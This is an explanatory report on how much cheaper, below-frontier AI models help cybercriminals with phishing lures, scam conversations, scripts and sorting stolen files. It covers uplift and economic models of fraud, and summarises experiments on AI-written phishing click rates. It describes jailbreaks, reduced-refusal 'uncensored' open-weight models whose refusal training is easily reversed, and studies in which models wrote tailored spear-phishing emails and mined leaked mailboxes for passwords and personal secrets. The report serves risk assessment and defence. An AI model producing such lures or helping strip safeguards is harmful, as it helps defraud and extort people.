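# How much AI models below the frontier help cybercriminals with phishing, translation, scripts and debugging

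## The tasks, the criminal trade and the meaning of uplift

Online criminals use AI language models to draft and translate messages, write and debug small programs, and go through large numbers of documents, much as office workers do. Little of this requires the most capable model available. A *below-frontier model*, one less capable than the best available at the time and usually cheap to use or free to download, can write a passable email in most widely spoken languages. It is harder to say how much this helps criminals, because people were running frauds in bulk long before such models existed.

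Public attention has mostly gone to the most capable models. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from that announcement and argues that the urgent problem is the "far more mundane" one of AI speeding up methods that attackers already use. The security company Rapid7, which watches underground markets, reaches a similar view in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). It reports that, contrary to expectations, attackers have not taken up autonomous hacking systems and use AI for routine jobs such as writing phishing messages, debugging code, translating what victims write and sorting stolen data. Rapid7 sells protection against these attackers, so its view of how much the help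 matters deserves some caution. Its list of jobs is better supported, since the EU's police agency, Europol, reports some of the same ones.

### Where the work falls in a crime

A fraudster usually finds victims, contacts and persuades them, takes their money and moves it out of reach. Breaking into a company's network involves more steps between choosing a victim and making money. The criminal has to get in, look around, and copy or lock files before having anything to sell or hold to ransom.

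The *lure* is the message or page meant to make a victim click, reply, pay or give up a password. Ordinary phishing sends the same lure to thousands of people. *Spear phishing* uses information about a particular person to tailor the lure to them, which takes research as well as writing. In *business email compromise*, the criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, so one well-judged message can be enough to carry out the fraud.

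Language becomes a larger burden when contact leads to conversation, as it often does. A romance or investment scam may take weeks of replies in the victim's language. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that fraud networks use AI to write conversation scripts for call-centre staff, and voice chatbots to screen victims before a human operator takes over. Criminals also need to translate text they read, such as a ransomware victim's replies or the emails in a foreign company's mailbox they have broken into.

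Cybercriminals use scripts at nearly every stage of their work. A fraudster needs a page that records what victims type, and an intruder needs small programs to list the machines on a network or gather certain kinds of files. Many of these jobs can be done with a *commodity script*, ready-made code that circulates free or cheaply among criminals. The work is in adapting the script to a new setting and finding out why it has stopped working.

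Criminals use models to summarise mostly after a theft. Someone who has copied half a million files from a law firm cannot read them all, and only a few may be worth money. A model can condense the files, pick out the sensitive or saleable parts, and gather details about a victim for a tailored threat. Rapid7 notes that any capable general-purpose model can do this.

To move the money, criminals still need bank accounts in other people's names, people willing to withdraw cash, and services that hide the path of a cryptocurrency payment. They also need physical supplies such as SIM cards. Europol describes a network of seven Latvians who ran 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, a service used for more than 49 million online accounts. Criminal associates travel to countries with loose registration rules to buy such cards in bulk. Where a shortage of SIM cards, bank accounts or people to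 withdraw cash limits a scheme, a model's help with the text may save the criminals effort without raising their takings, because better-written messages don't relieve the shortage.

### What a criminal could already buy

*Cybercrime-as-a-service* is the trade in which specialists rent or sell tools, access and infrastructure to other criminals. It lets someone run a phishing campaign without building or hosting the pages. LabHost, one such service, opened in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. According to Europol's *Organised crime online*, customers paid a monthly subscription for a customisable service that included phishing kits, which are ready-made imitations of real login pages with code that collects what victims type. A year-long operation against the platform ended with 37 arrests in April 2024.

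Other suppliers cover other stages. Europol's *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025) describes brokers of stolen logins who rent infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords and other data from an infected computer. They also run phishing campaigns through dropper services, which plant malware through networks of hijacked machines. According to a summary of the assessment by the news site Piracy Monitor, manuals, tutorials and individual coaching are also on sale. Europol calls forums key entry points for aspiring cybercriminals, who find tutorials and recruiters there. Both assessments postdate chatbots, so they cannot show how old each of these offerings is. But none of them depends on a language model, and kits, leaked malware and paid tuition were already familiar by 2022.

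Criminals also had help with language. Google Translate launched in 2006 and became much more fluent after it switched to neural networks in 2016. Criminals faking a bank notice hardly needed to write anything, because they could copy a real one. They could copy code too. The source code of the banking malware Zeus leaked in 2011, and that of Mirai, which hijacks household devices, leaked in 2016. Other criminals built variants of both. For work that software and copying couldn't do, criminals could hire people, from freelance programmers to whole call centres.

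But these methods have weaknesses, and a language model has the most room to help where they fall short. Machine translation converts a finished text, so it gives little help to someone who must improvise replies for three weeks while posing convincingly as a Danish accountant. Spam filters catch a template more easily once thousands of people have sent it. Hired helpers cost money and may talk to the police.

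### Uplift

*Uplift* is how much better, faster or more cheaply someone does a task with an AI model than with the best means they would otherwise use. That alternative is the *baseline*, and it might be a search engine, templates, translation software, bought tools or hired help. A test that measures only how well the model performs can't establish uplift, because it doesn't measure how well people do with the baseline.

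The uplift a model gives a criminal can vary widely while its ability stays the same, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a criminal owns a phishing kit whose fake parcel notice, copied from a real courier's, gets 5 in every 100 recipients to click. A model then writes a flawless notice from scratch, which also gets 5. The model has saved the criminal perhaps twenty minutes of work but hasn't increased the number of clicks. Next the criminal targets Finland, speaks no Finnish, and has a clumsy machine-translated notice that gets 2 clicks per 100 recipients. If the model's Finnish notice gets 5, the same model has more than doubled the number of clicks.

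Uplift can take four forms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Quality rises when a lure persuades more of the people who read it. Volume rises when the same crew can send more lures or keep more conversations going. Cost falls when the work takes less time or less hired help, which may make the crime more profitable even with no additional victims. Finally, people who could not have managed the scheme before may take part. This is hard to observe, since an investigator would have to know who would otherwise have stayed out.

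RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which compared people attempting hacking challenges with and without AI, separates "onboarding" uplift from "execution" uplift. Onboarding uplift gives a beginner enough basic skill and motivation to continue past the first steps, while execution uplift improves performance across all the tasks. A beginner may get a lot of onboarding uplift but little execution uplift, and so start some crimes without finishing them.

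The baseline also changes over time. By 2026 anyone with a browser could use an ordinary chatbot for free, so the alternative to a specially obtained model is often that chatbot. In that case, the uplift is only how much more the specially obtained model helps the criminal than the free one would.

### Refusals and open weights

Two equally capable models may differ in how often they decline requests. Developers train most models to decline requests that appear harmful, which is called *refusal*. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A *reduced-refusal model* is one that someone has altered or released so that it seldom refuses, while keeping most of its ability. People who share such models often label them "uncensored", and some sellers advertise *criminal chatbots*, such as WormGPT, as unrestricted.

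An *open-weight model* is suited to such alteration because anyone can download, run and change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, outside the developer's control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, sets out the consequences. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor use, screen requests and ban accounts. Once the weights are public, it can no longer apply those measures to every copy or recall the copies. The released weights retain the effects of refusal training, but people who hold them can often reverse it easily.

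It is less clear how much refusals ever hindered the everyday tasks. *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, was an early attempt to match what models could do to the phases of an attack and to different kinds of attacker. It observes that output useful for hacking, such as a script or the text of an email, closely resembles output with legitimate uses. A request for a polite note about changed bank details reads the same whether it comes from a supplier or from someone posing as one. Safeguards did make models less useful to novices who asked for general instruction in hacking, although even novices found ways around them. A reduced-refusal model should therefore add most when a request reveals its purpose, and least when it looks like office work.

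### A moving line

"Below frontier" means less capable than the best current models, so the level of ability it refers to changes from month to month. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. In May, it reported that the most capable open-weight models since January 2026 had trailed the leading closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, by an average of four months on that index.

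Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are somewhat higher. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model and the strongest downloadable one on Epoch AI's cyber index. Estimates also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public test data and 8 to 10 months on those with private data, which suggests that public scores overstate what open models can do.

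Such a lag can be short. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which has few safeguards, could build complete exploits five months after Anthropic kept that ability from general release in April. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's maker. Models small enough for a home computer take longer to catch up, though perhaps not much longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

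Prices are also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about $300 per thousand questions. Less than 18 months later, it cost 40 cents. The price falls fastest, 75-fold a year, when a level of performance is new, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. The slower rate is the relevant one for a criminal content with an older level of ability, and it is near the bottom of the 5- to 10-fold range estimated separately in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what people pay in the market. AISI's tests give a more direct comparison. On hacking tasks that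 both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the downloadable DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

Today's cheap model may therefore match a leading model of a year or two earlier. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, scores 146, while o3, OpenAI's leading model of April 2025, scores 147. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025, scores 141. An experiment that gave people GPT-4 in 2023 thus tested a weaker model than anyone can now run without supervision, and its results are better evidence about today's below-frontier models than about today's best. These indexes do not measure lures or translation, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. For simple writing, the lag probably matters less than the figures suggest, since a model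 that already writes a convincing email has little to gain from the next release.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study uplift in several ways, each suited to a different question. They use economic models to estimate when cheaper text or code would raise a criminal's profit, given assumptions about the rest of the business. Experiments that send people AI-written messages measure whether the lures persuade them. Experiments that set people hacking tasks with and without an AI model come closest to measuring uplift as defined, but only for those volunteers and tasks. Tests of AI models alone show what a model can produce and how often it refuses. Researchers learn from markets and forums what criminals buy and what they tell one another about it, but seldom how the work turned out. AI companies can read the conversations of accounts they ban, and some classify what they find with MITRE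 ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, but they cannot see what people do with downloaded models. Counts of attacks and losses can show whether harm has grown, but rarely why. Investigations and court cases can establish what a particular offender did with a model, and sometimes what that person could do without one.

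## Economic models of what cheaper text and code are worth to a criminal

A scammer can send a million emails for next to nothing. The expense comes from writing back to everyone who answers, perhaps for weeks, when many will grow suspicious and drop out without paying. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this to explain why so many fraudsters said they were from Nigeria when everyone had heard of Nigerian scams. He treats the people who take up the scammer's effort and yield nothing as false positives, like healthy patients whom a medical test flags as ill. According to *Why Nigeria?* (2012), a summary of the argument on the statistics blog StatsChat, dealing with people who respond is the largest cost in a spam operation. A far-fetched story of West African riches puts off nearly everyone who would have dropped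 out later, so the scammer deals mostly with people who may pay.

### When a reply is worth answering

A reply is worth pursuing only if *p* × *G* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the replier pays, *G* is the gain from one who does, and *C* is the cost of the conversation. The break-even chance is therefore *C*/*G*. For example, using invented figures, if the gain is $2,000 and each conversation takes $20 of labour, the scammer breaks even when 1 in 100 repliers pays. If using a language model for the conversation cuts the cost to $0.50, the break-even rate falls to 1 in 4,000.

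Cheaper conversations also change which email the scammer should send. Suppose a far-fetched email to a million people brings 100 replies and 5 payments, while a believable one brings 5,000 replies and 20 payments.

| First message | Replies | Payments | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at $0.50 a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched | 100 | 5 | $8,000 | $9,950 |
| Believable | 5,000 | 20 | −$60,000 | $37,500 |

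The believable message loses heavily at the old price, because the crew must talk to 4,980 people who never pay, but at the new price it earns almost four times as much as the far-fetched one. So if models make conversation cheap, scammers should send more believable openings and pursue people who are more sceptical. They should also pursue poorer people, because each victim needs to yield less. If 1 replier in 100 pays, scammers break even on $20 conversations when each payer yields $2,000, and on $0.50 conversations when each yields $50.

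Herley also accounts for how rare victims are. A criminal has some imperfect way of telling likely payers from everyone else, and it has to be better when payers are rarer. If a fraction *d* of the population would pay, the method must be roughly (*C*/*G*) × (1 − *d*)/*d* times as likely to select a given payer as a given non-payer. With one payer in 10,000 people and the invented figures above, that factor is about 100 when a conversation costs $20 and about 2.5 when it costs $0.50. Few criminals could reach 100, but a crude mailing list might be good enough to reach 2.5. Herley shows that making victims ten times rarer can cut the number a scammer finds a thousandfold. Rarity also makes it harder to learn to recognise victims, because a scammer learns this only by finding many of them. Cheap conversation eases both problems, and might make fraud profitable in populations that scammers used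 to leave alone.

A fairly poor model would be good enough for much of this work. Even if it persuades only half as many repliers as a human would, the break-even threshold falls twentyfold, from 1 in 100 repliers who would pay a human to 1 in 2,000. A person is still worth the $20 for the most promising repliers, because on these figures the human brings in more profit than the model wherever the chance that a replier would pay a human is above about 1 in 50. A sensible crew would let software handle most repliers and pass the best prospects to people. This is close to the arrangement Europol describes, in which voice chatbots screen victims before an operator takes over.

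The model omits some costs that don't fall with the price of text. Someone who replies and then grows suspicious may report the criminal's bank account or phone number, and 5,000 repliers will make more reports than 100. If these reports add a dollar of expected loss per conversation, the cost per conversation is $1.50 and the threshold is 1 in 1,333.

### Work that better writing leaves untouched

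Most frauds also involve labour other than conversation. A crew might work 50 hours a week and spend 10 of them writing. If the writing took no time, the crew could spend those 10 hours on the work that used to fill the other 40. It could then run 50/40 as much fraud, a gain of 25%, which is the most any writing tool could add. In general, where writing is a share *s* of the labour, eliminating the writing time multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *s*). A model that halved the writing time would raise this crew's output by 11%.

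Herley's effect is smaller for the same reason. If only $4 of the $20 conversation is writing, and the rest goes on phone calls and walking victims through a payment, free writing lowers the cost to $16 and the threshold to 1 in 125, rather than 1 in 4,000. But *s* varies widely between crimes. In a romance scam run entirely by text, writing might be four-fifths of the work, and the formula allows a fivefold increase. People who disagree about how much models help fraudsters may be thinking of different frauds.

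No one seems to have measured *s* well, though descriptions of the trade suggest that plenty of the work falls outside it. Lusthaus (2025), a study of cybercriminals in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, lists managers, street criminals and protectors alongside coders. *Crime is boring*, a criminological paper on the Cambridge computer laboratory's site, describes an industry that hands tedious maintenance to poorly paid contractors. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, count automating administration, cashing out and customer management among the key barriers to scale. Replacing contractors saves little money where they are cheap, but answering customers also involves writing text, so a model could do some of the tedious work as well as write lures.

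Other limits remain however many hours a crew saves. Mail filters block messages partly on the basis of their sender and links, which better prose doesn't change. Providers ban email and social media accounts, which the crew then has to replace. It also needs *money mules*, people who let criminals use their bank accounts, and a way of cashing out. If its mules can take 30 payments a month and it already collects 30, free text adds nothing to its income until it recruits more mules. Rival crews with the same model would be recruiting too, and would presumably bid up the price of mules.

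Criminals would also be writing to the same finite pool of potential victims. Someone who has lost their savings, or has already seen several similar messages that week, is a poor prospect for the next criminal. One criminal's gain from a model may therefore come partly at the expense of others, in which case adding up individual gains would overstate the growth in crime.

### Crime as a start-up

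Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, put such limits in order by treating cybercrime as entrepreneurship. A new kind of crime, in their account, passes through six stages:

1. *Preconditions.* Some infrastructure has to exist before anyone can try the crime, as cryptocurrency did for modern ransomware.
2. *Barriers to entry.* Would-be criminals need particular skills or resources.
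3. *Pathways to scale.* Those who get in look for ways to turn an experiment into a business.
4. *Bottlenecks.* Scarce inputs slow the growth of the business.
5. *Weak defence.* The crime keeps growing only while defenders are absent or ineffective.
6. *Saturation.* Competition for victims or resources sets a final limit.

Criminals go through these stages without outside finance. On the group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compare this to running a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Profits have to cover the criminals' own pay as well as any new product. A model that costs cents to use, or nothing to download, suits such a business better than a tool that needs heavy upfront investment.

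The stage a crime has reached helps explain why the same model can be worth much more to a criminal in one language than in another. Bulk phishing in English is at a late stage, so existing limits restrict how much a better email can help. A scam in a language that fraudsters used to avoid is at an earlier stage, where the lack of fluent writers may be the main barrier. Hughes and his co-authors, who test the start-up view against forum posts, report signs that saturation is holding back some new AI-related harms.

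The framework classifies causes but doesn't measure them, so it can't be used to calculate when a bottleneck will take effect. It can also fit a criminal business that fails as well as one that succeeds. It is most useful for checking forecasts that infer more crime at the sixth stage directly from an easier second stage.

### What a model can find in stolen documents

The economic models discussed so far concern the cost of reaching and persuading victims. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) covers the money a criminal can make from a computer after breaking into it. It sets the value of an attack equal to the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it. Attackers pay that cost up front, and it is high enough that they need many victims to cover it, too many to study individually.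 Ransomware fits this pattern well because it locks every machine in the same way and nearly everyone wants their files back. Software that could read each victim's files would let a gang attack many victims and still tailor its demands to each one.

To test this, the researchers used the Enron archive, half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first had language models search the emails for passwords, credit card numbers and social security numbers, and compared the results with those of an ordinary Google scanning tool that companies use to prevent leaks. The scanner found just over 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its hits were false. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its hits were correct. Running the scanner over the whole archive cost $1.50, against $60 to $100 for the cheapest language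 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers calculated that the language model was the better buy if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that removing false hits cost nothing.

These were small, cheap models even in May 2025, so models below the frontier could already do this part of document reading. They also kept their accuracy across languages. On 1,000 documents translated from English, half of them containing passwords, the number of passwords the language model found varied by no more than 6% from one language to another. The scanner did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English, but it found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English total. In scanned government files on the Kennedy assassination, a model correctly identified 708 social security numbers, while text-recognition software followed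 by a scanner found 142.

In a harder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read all of each employee's mail together and described that person's relationships. It correctly inferred that one trader was having an affair with a colleague, which it could do only by combining many messages. No other model tested did this reliably, and covering the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars.

By a rough estimate, the model's price was already about competitive with cheap human labour. At ten seconds an email, a person would take nearly 1,400 hours to read half a million emails, which would cost about $7,000 at $5 an hour. The paper's conclusion that such attacks were still too expensive "for now" also dates from May 2025. Even at the slowest rate of price decline that Roodman and Bye report, 4.7-fold a year, several thousand dollars would have fallen to several hundred by the end of 2026, if the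 cost of reading a mailbox has followed the same trend.

The test is better evidence about search than about extortion. Enron's staff wrote their emails around the turn of the century, when people more often sent passwords by email, and Carlini and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact counts. The archive has also been public for over twenty years, so the models may have been trained on parts of it. One example of an affair does not show how often a model finds real secrets or invents false ones. The test also did not involve frightening a victim into paying, which takes further work and exposes the blackmailer. However, investigators have since described extortion cases in which criminals used AI to analyse stolen files.

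Herley's problem of rare victims applies here too. When the researchers had an open-weight model search a million random images from the web, it flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were. At about a cent an image, the search cost some $10,000, or more than $800 for each useful find. A stolen laptop should hold a higher share of valuable documents than the web, but plenty of laptops contain nothing worth a ransom. Carlini and colleagues argue that errors matter little, because if a tenth of attempts fail, the criminal loses only a tenth of the value. That holds when a failure goes unnoticed and does no other harm. But they also note that when phishing is sent from a hijacked account, one suspicious recipient can alert the account's owner and end the scheme.

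### Marginal risk

All these calculations depend on what the criminal would otherwise have done. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases a method for judging open-weight models on that comparison. It defines *marginal risk* as the risk a model adds to what existing technology, or a closed model, already allows. An analyst first states who would do what harm, and with what resources, then describes the level of that harm without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the assessment.

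The paper scores seven earlier studies against these steps, including one by Hazell (2023) on spear phishing with language models. Hazell's study clearly set out the threat, in which a low-skilled criminal plans the campaign and has a model write the personalised emails. It partly covered the existing level of spear phishing and possible new defences. But it did not analyse how well existing protections in email services and operating systems work, whether open models help anyone get past them, or whether such emails were already cheap to write. Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven studies, and stress that a study with gaps isn't necessarily wrong but can't show an increase in risk on its own.

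Their main point about phishing is that a filter's job is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the message. If a filter blocks an email because of its link, the quality of the prose doesn't matter. The argument is weaker for filters that recognise repeated wording, since a model can write every copy differently, and weaker still for frauds such as business email compromise, which may need no link. The same paper suggests, in discussing disinformation, that distributing text probably costs more than writing it. That comparison fits bulk phishing better than it fits a three-week romance scam.

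When the baseline is a free chatbot, the marginal risk depends partly on how reliably that chatbot refuses criminal requests. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed models' safeguards also fail, so an analyst can't assume that a closed model would have stopped the criminal.

The framework has held up better than some of the conclusions reached with it. In 2024 the paper concluded that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but by 2026 the downloadable GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits.

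### Putting numbers on the whole chain

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of criminals or groups attempting the attack, how often each attempts it in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each necessary step in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

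Their example of ransomware against small firms starts with a baseline without AI. Ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success does about $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. Only about a fifth of that damage is ransom, which averages $165,000 per successful attack, counting victims who refuse to pay. Each group would therefore take in about $2.1 million a year before expenses. The rest of the damage is the cost of recovery, so an estimate of the harm AI does can be several times larger than what the AI is worth to the criminals.

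Because the formula multiplies the four quantities, modest improvements compound. If AI raised each quantity by 20%, the total would slightly more than double. But the formula doesn't lower the chance of success as more criminals join in, as Anderson and colleagues' saturation stage implies it should. Murray and colleagues also leave out any response by defenders because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster.

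Of the nine scenarios, the amateur's invoice fraud showed the largest increase due to the best AI available in October 2025. In this scenario, a criminal with a budget of up to $1,000 researches a small or medium-sized firm, phishes an employee and alters a genuine invoice in the mailbox. The reasons given for the increase were help with personalised emails and with gathering information about targets. The number of attempts per criminal was not the main source of change in any of the nine scenarios, partly because more attempts require more infrastructure and attract more police attention. Open-weight models had probably matched the best AI of October 2025 by mid-2026, given the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in hacking ability.

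Those reasons came from a language model. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team invited took part. They gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, but only for the ransomware attack on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, including the phishing one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Where the team could compare the two methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. The simulated estimates implied a fall in risk for two scenarios, which the team attributes partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had.

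The estimates for phishing have a further problem, because the experts, real and simulated, based each quantity on the hardest task an AI could solve in two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench. Neither measures persuasion, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a benchmark for social engineering. Their baseline is a world in which AI cannot solve even the easiest of the chosen problems. But a model can write a convincing email long before it can break into anything, so the baseline, which is supposed to be free of AI help, might already include some help with phishing. A later model may also solve every hacking problem without writing better phishing emails than its predecessor.

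The ranges are wide even for ransomware. With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of annual damage from the small-firm attack run from $9 million to $1.7 billion, excluding the top and bottom 5%. The most likely value, $103 million, is almost the same as the figure without AI, though the two come from different calculations. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The phishing result is best treated as a structured guess that agrees with other reasons to expect AI to help with phishing.

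Their models can't be used to estimate what a reduced-refusal model adds, because they assume that every criminal already has full use of the AI's abilities. The team suggests that later versions could multiply the result by the chance that a criminal gets past the safeguards. That would cap the value of removing refusals, much as the value of free writing is capped. If criminals already got the help they wanted nine times in ten, a model that never refused could raise the harm added by AI by at most a ninth, but if they got it one time in ten, that harm could rise tenfold.

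## Experiments on people who receive AI-written phishing and scam messages

Researchers have to assume how often a lure works when they build economic models, but they can measure it in experiments, at least up to the first click. In most of these experiments, they send people harmless lures, some written by AI and some by humans, and record the click rate, which is the share of people who click the link. Click rates for AI-written messages range from below 4% to 56%. Much of that spread comes from who received the messages and what they knew beforehand, so comparisons within each experiment are more informative than the rates themselves.

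### The study behind "54% against 12%"

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The volunteers gave their university and field of work. Each then received one of four kinds of message, assigned at random.

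| Group | What recipients got | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Spam from the researchers' own inboxes, reworded | 12% |
| Human experts | One carefully written message for the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A message based on a profile of each person | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with corrections by the researchers | 56% |

For the AI groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web and compiled the profiles, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of people. Both models were among the best in 2024 but are now well below the frontier, so the result reasonably indicates what a cheap model can write today.

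With about 25 people in each group, 12% is three people and 54% is 13 or 14. That is enough to show that the better messages beat the control, but not that the AI equalled the experts. By the usual margin of error, the AI's true click rate could have been more than 25 percentage points above or below theirs. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), also reports that a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of those 11 recipients, 72% clicked, compared with about 5 of the other 13, or 38%. The gap between the two versions could easily be chance, but the experts' 54% is an average over both.

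Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report brought two of these numbers to a far larger audience, giving 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for standard attempts. The experiment is almost certainly the source, since it came out the year before and its AI and control groups had exactly these results. The two figures compare messages that suited their readers with one that mostly didn't, though when quoted alone they seem to compare AI with humans. The human experts also reached 54%, and the 12% came from a spam message that the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it.

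The claim that AI saves labour is easier to believe. Two of the researchers took about 34 minutes per target to research four people and write to them by hand. Correcting the AI's work took under three minutes a message, and emails left uncorrected cost about 4 cents each.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. The estimate depends heavily on how they count the experts' time. They count 30 minutes of labour for every expert email, although the experts wrote one message and sent it to everyone in the group. The journal version assumes that each victim yields $136, that 2.35% of clicks make money (a median from legitimate online marketing), and that the criminal could otherwise earn the world's average wage. On those assumptions, the experts make $1.20 an hour above that wage and the AI makes $98 an hour above it. Spreading the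 half-hour over the 24 people who got the message raises the experts' profit to about $80 an hour.

The researchers note that a single message would suit a larger and more varied audience less well, so the AI's advantage should grow as targets become more varied. They also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which Herley considered the main cost of fraud.

### Small models and 7,741 university staff

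*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, in Germany, as part of the university's phishing training. Given an email address, the researchers' software searched the web for its owner, summarised what it found and wrote a tailored message. It used open-weight models, which any criminal could download, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. These models were well below the frontier at the time. The smaller ones often wrote badly structured emails until the researchers trained them further.

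For comparison, a researcher with phishing expertise wrote personalized emails to 100 of the employees, spending seven minutes on each and using the same information as the software. Other employees received a generic message, either a password-reset notice written by people or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

The overall click rate was 10.0% for the AI's personalized emails and 3.9% for the generic ones. A fairer comparison includes only employees with public information online, because nearly half the staff had none, could receive only generic messages, and clicked less.

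| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personal, by small open-weight models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by GPT-4o | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by people | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

On this comparison, the AI's personalized emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones, not "almost triple" as stated in the paper's abstract. Because so few people in this group clicked on generic messages, the true ratio could be from about 1.25 to 2.5.

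Even that gain may come partly from the subject of the email. The personal messages were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Goel, Williams and Dincelli (2017) on 7,225 undergraduates, which did not involve a language model. A threat about course registration got 37.3% to click, nearly three times the average of 13.3% across all the messages.

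The human researcher did more than twice as well as the small models with the same facts about the same kind of people, so the models' weakness lay in how they used the information. Employees with the most public information also clicked least, at 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for those with little and 12.1% for those with a moderate amount. This points to the same weakness, because Czybik and colleagues found that longer profiles led to vaguer emails, which kept fewer of the concrete details and were less related to the person's interests. People with long profiles might also be warier, though they weren't significantly less likely to click on generic messages.

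A more capable model might close some of this gap. In an informal trial with a few volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models. Earlier experiments are loosely consistent with this. According to Czybik and colleagues, emails by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44% in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an experiment with 112 people, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79%. A year later, emails by Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the click rate of those by human experts. But the AI rate had risen by only 10 points while the human rate had fallen by 25, so differences in participants and messages may explain much of the AI's apparent catching-up.

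The small models' advantage was price. Each of their emails took about 45 seconds and cost about 3 cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. The researcher needed 29 minutes of work per click, which costs about $1.10 at the average world wage that Heiding and colleagues use ($2.25 an hour) and about $17 at their American wage ($34.55). The AI is therefore about four times cheaper than a worker at the world wage and more than fifty times cheaper than one at the American wage. A criminal with thousands of possible targets would do better with the software, but one who wants to reach a particular firm's accountant has only a few people to write to, and the extra clicks from a skilled human may well be worth $17 each.

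Three other workplace trials, which Czybik and colleagues summarise, used AI to write generic messages rather than ones tailored to individuals. Weinz and colleagues (2025) tested 36,699 people at three organisations and found click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. The AI's emails outperformed conventional ones in some cases. Bethany and colleagues (2025) imitated messages sent from a colleague's hijacked account in a trial with 9,129 people at a university, and found that the AI's messages worked as well as those written by humans. Sniegowski (2025) tested 23,743 people and found that emails from specially trained models often seemed more credible.

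### Fluent writing and personal information

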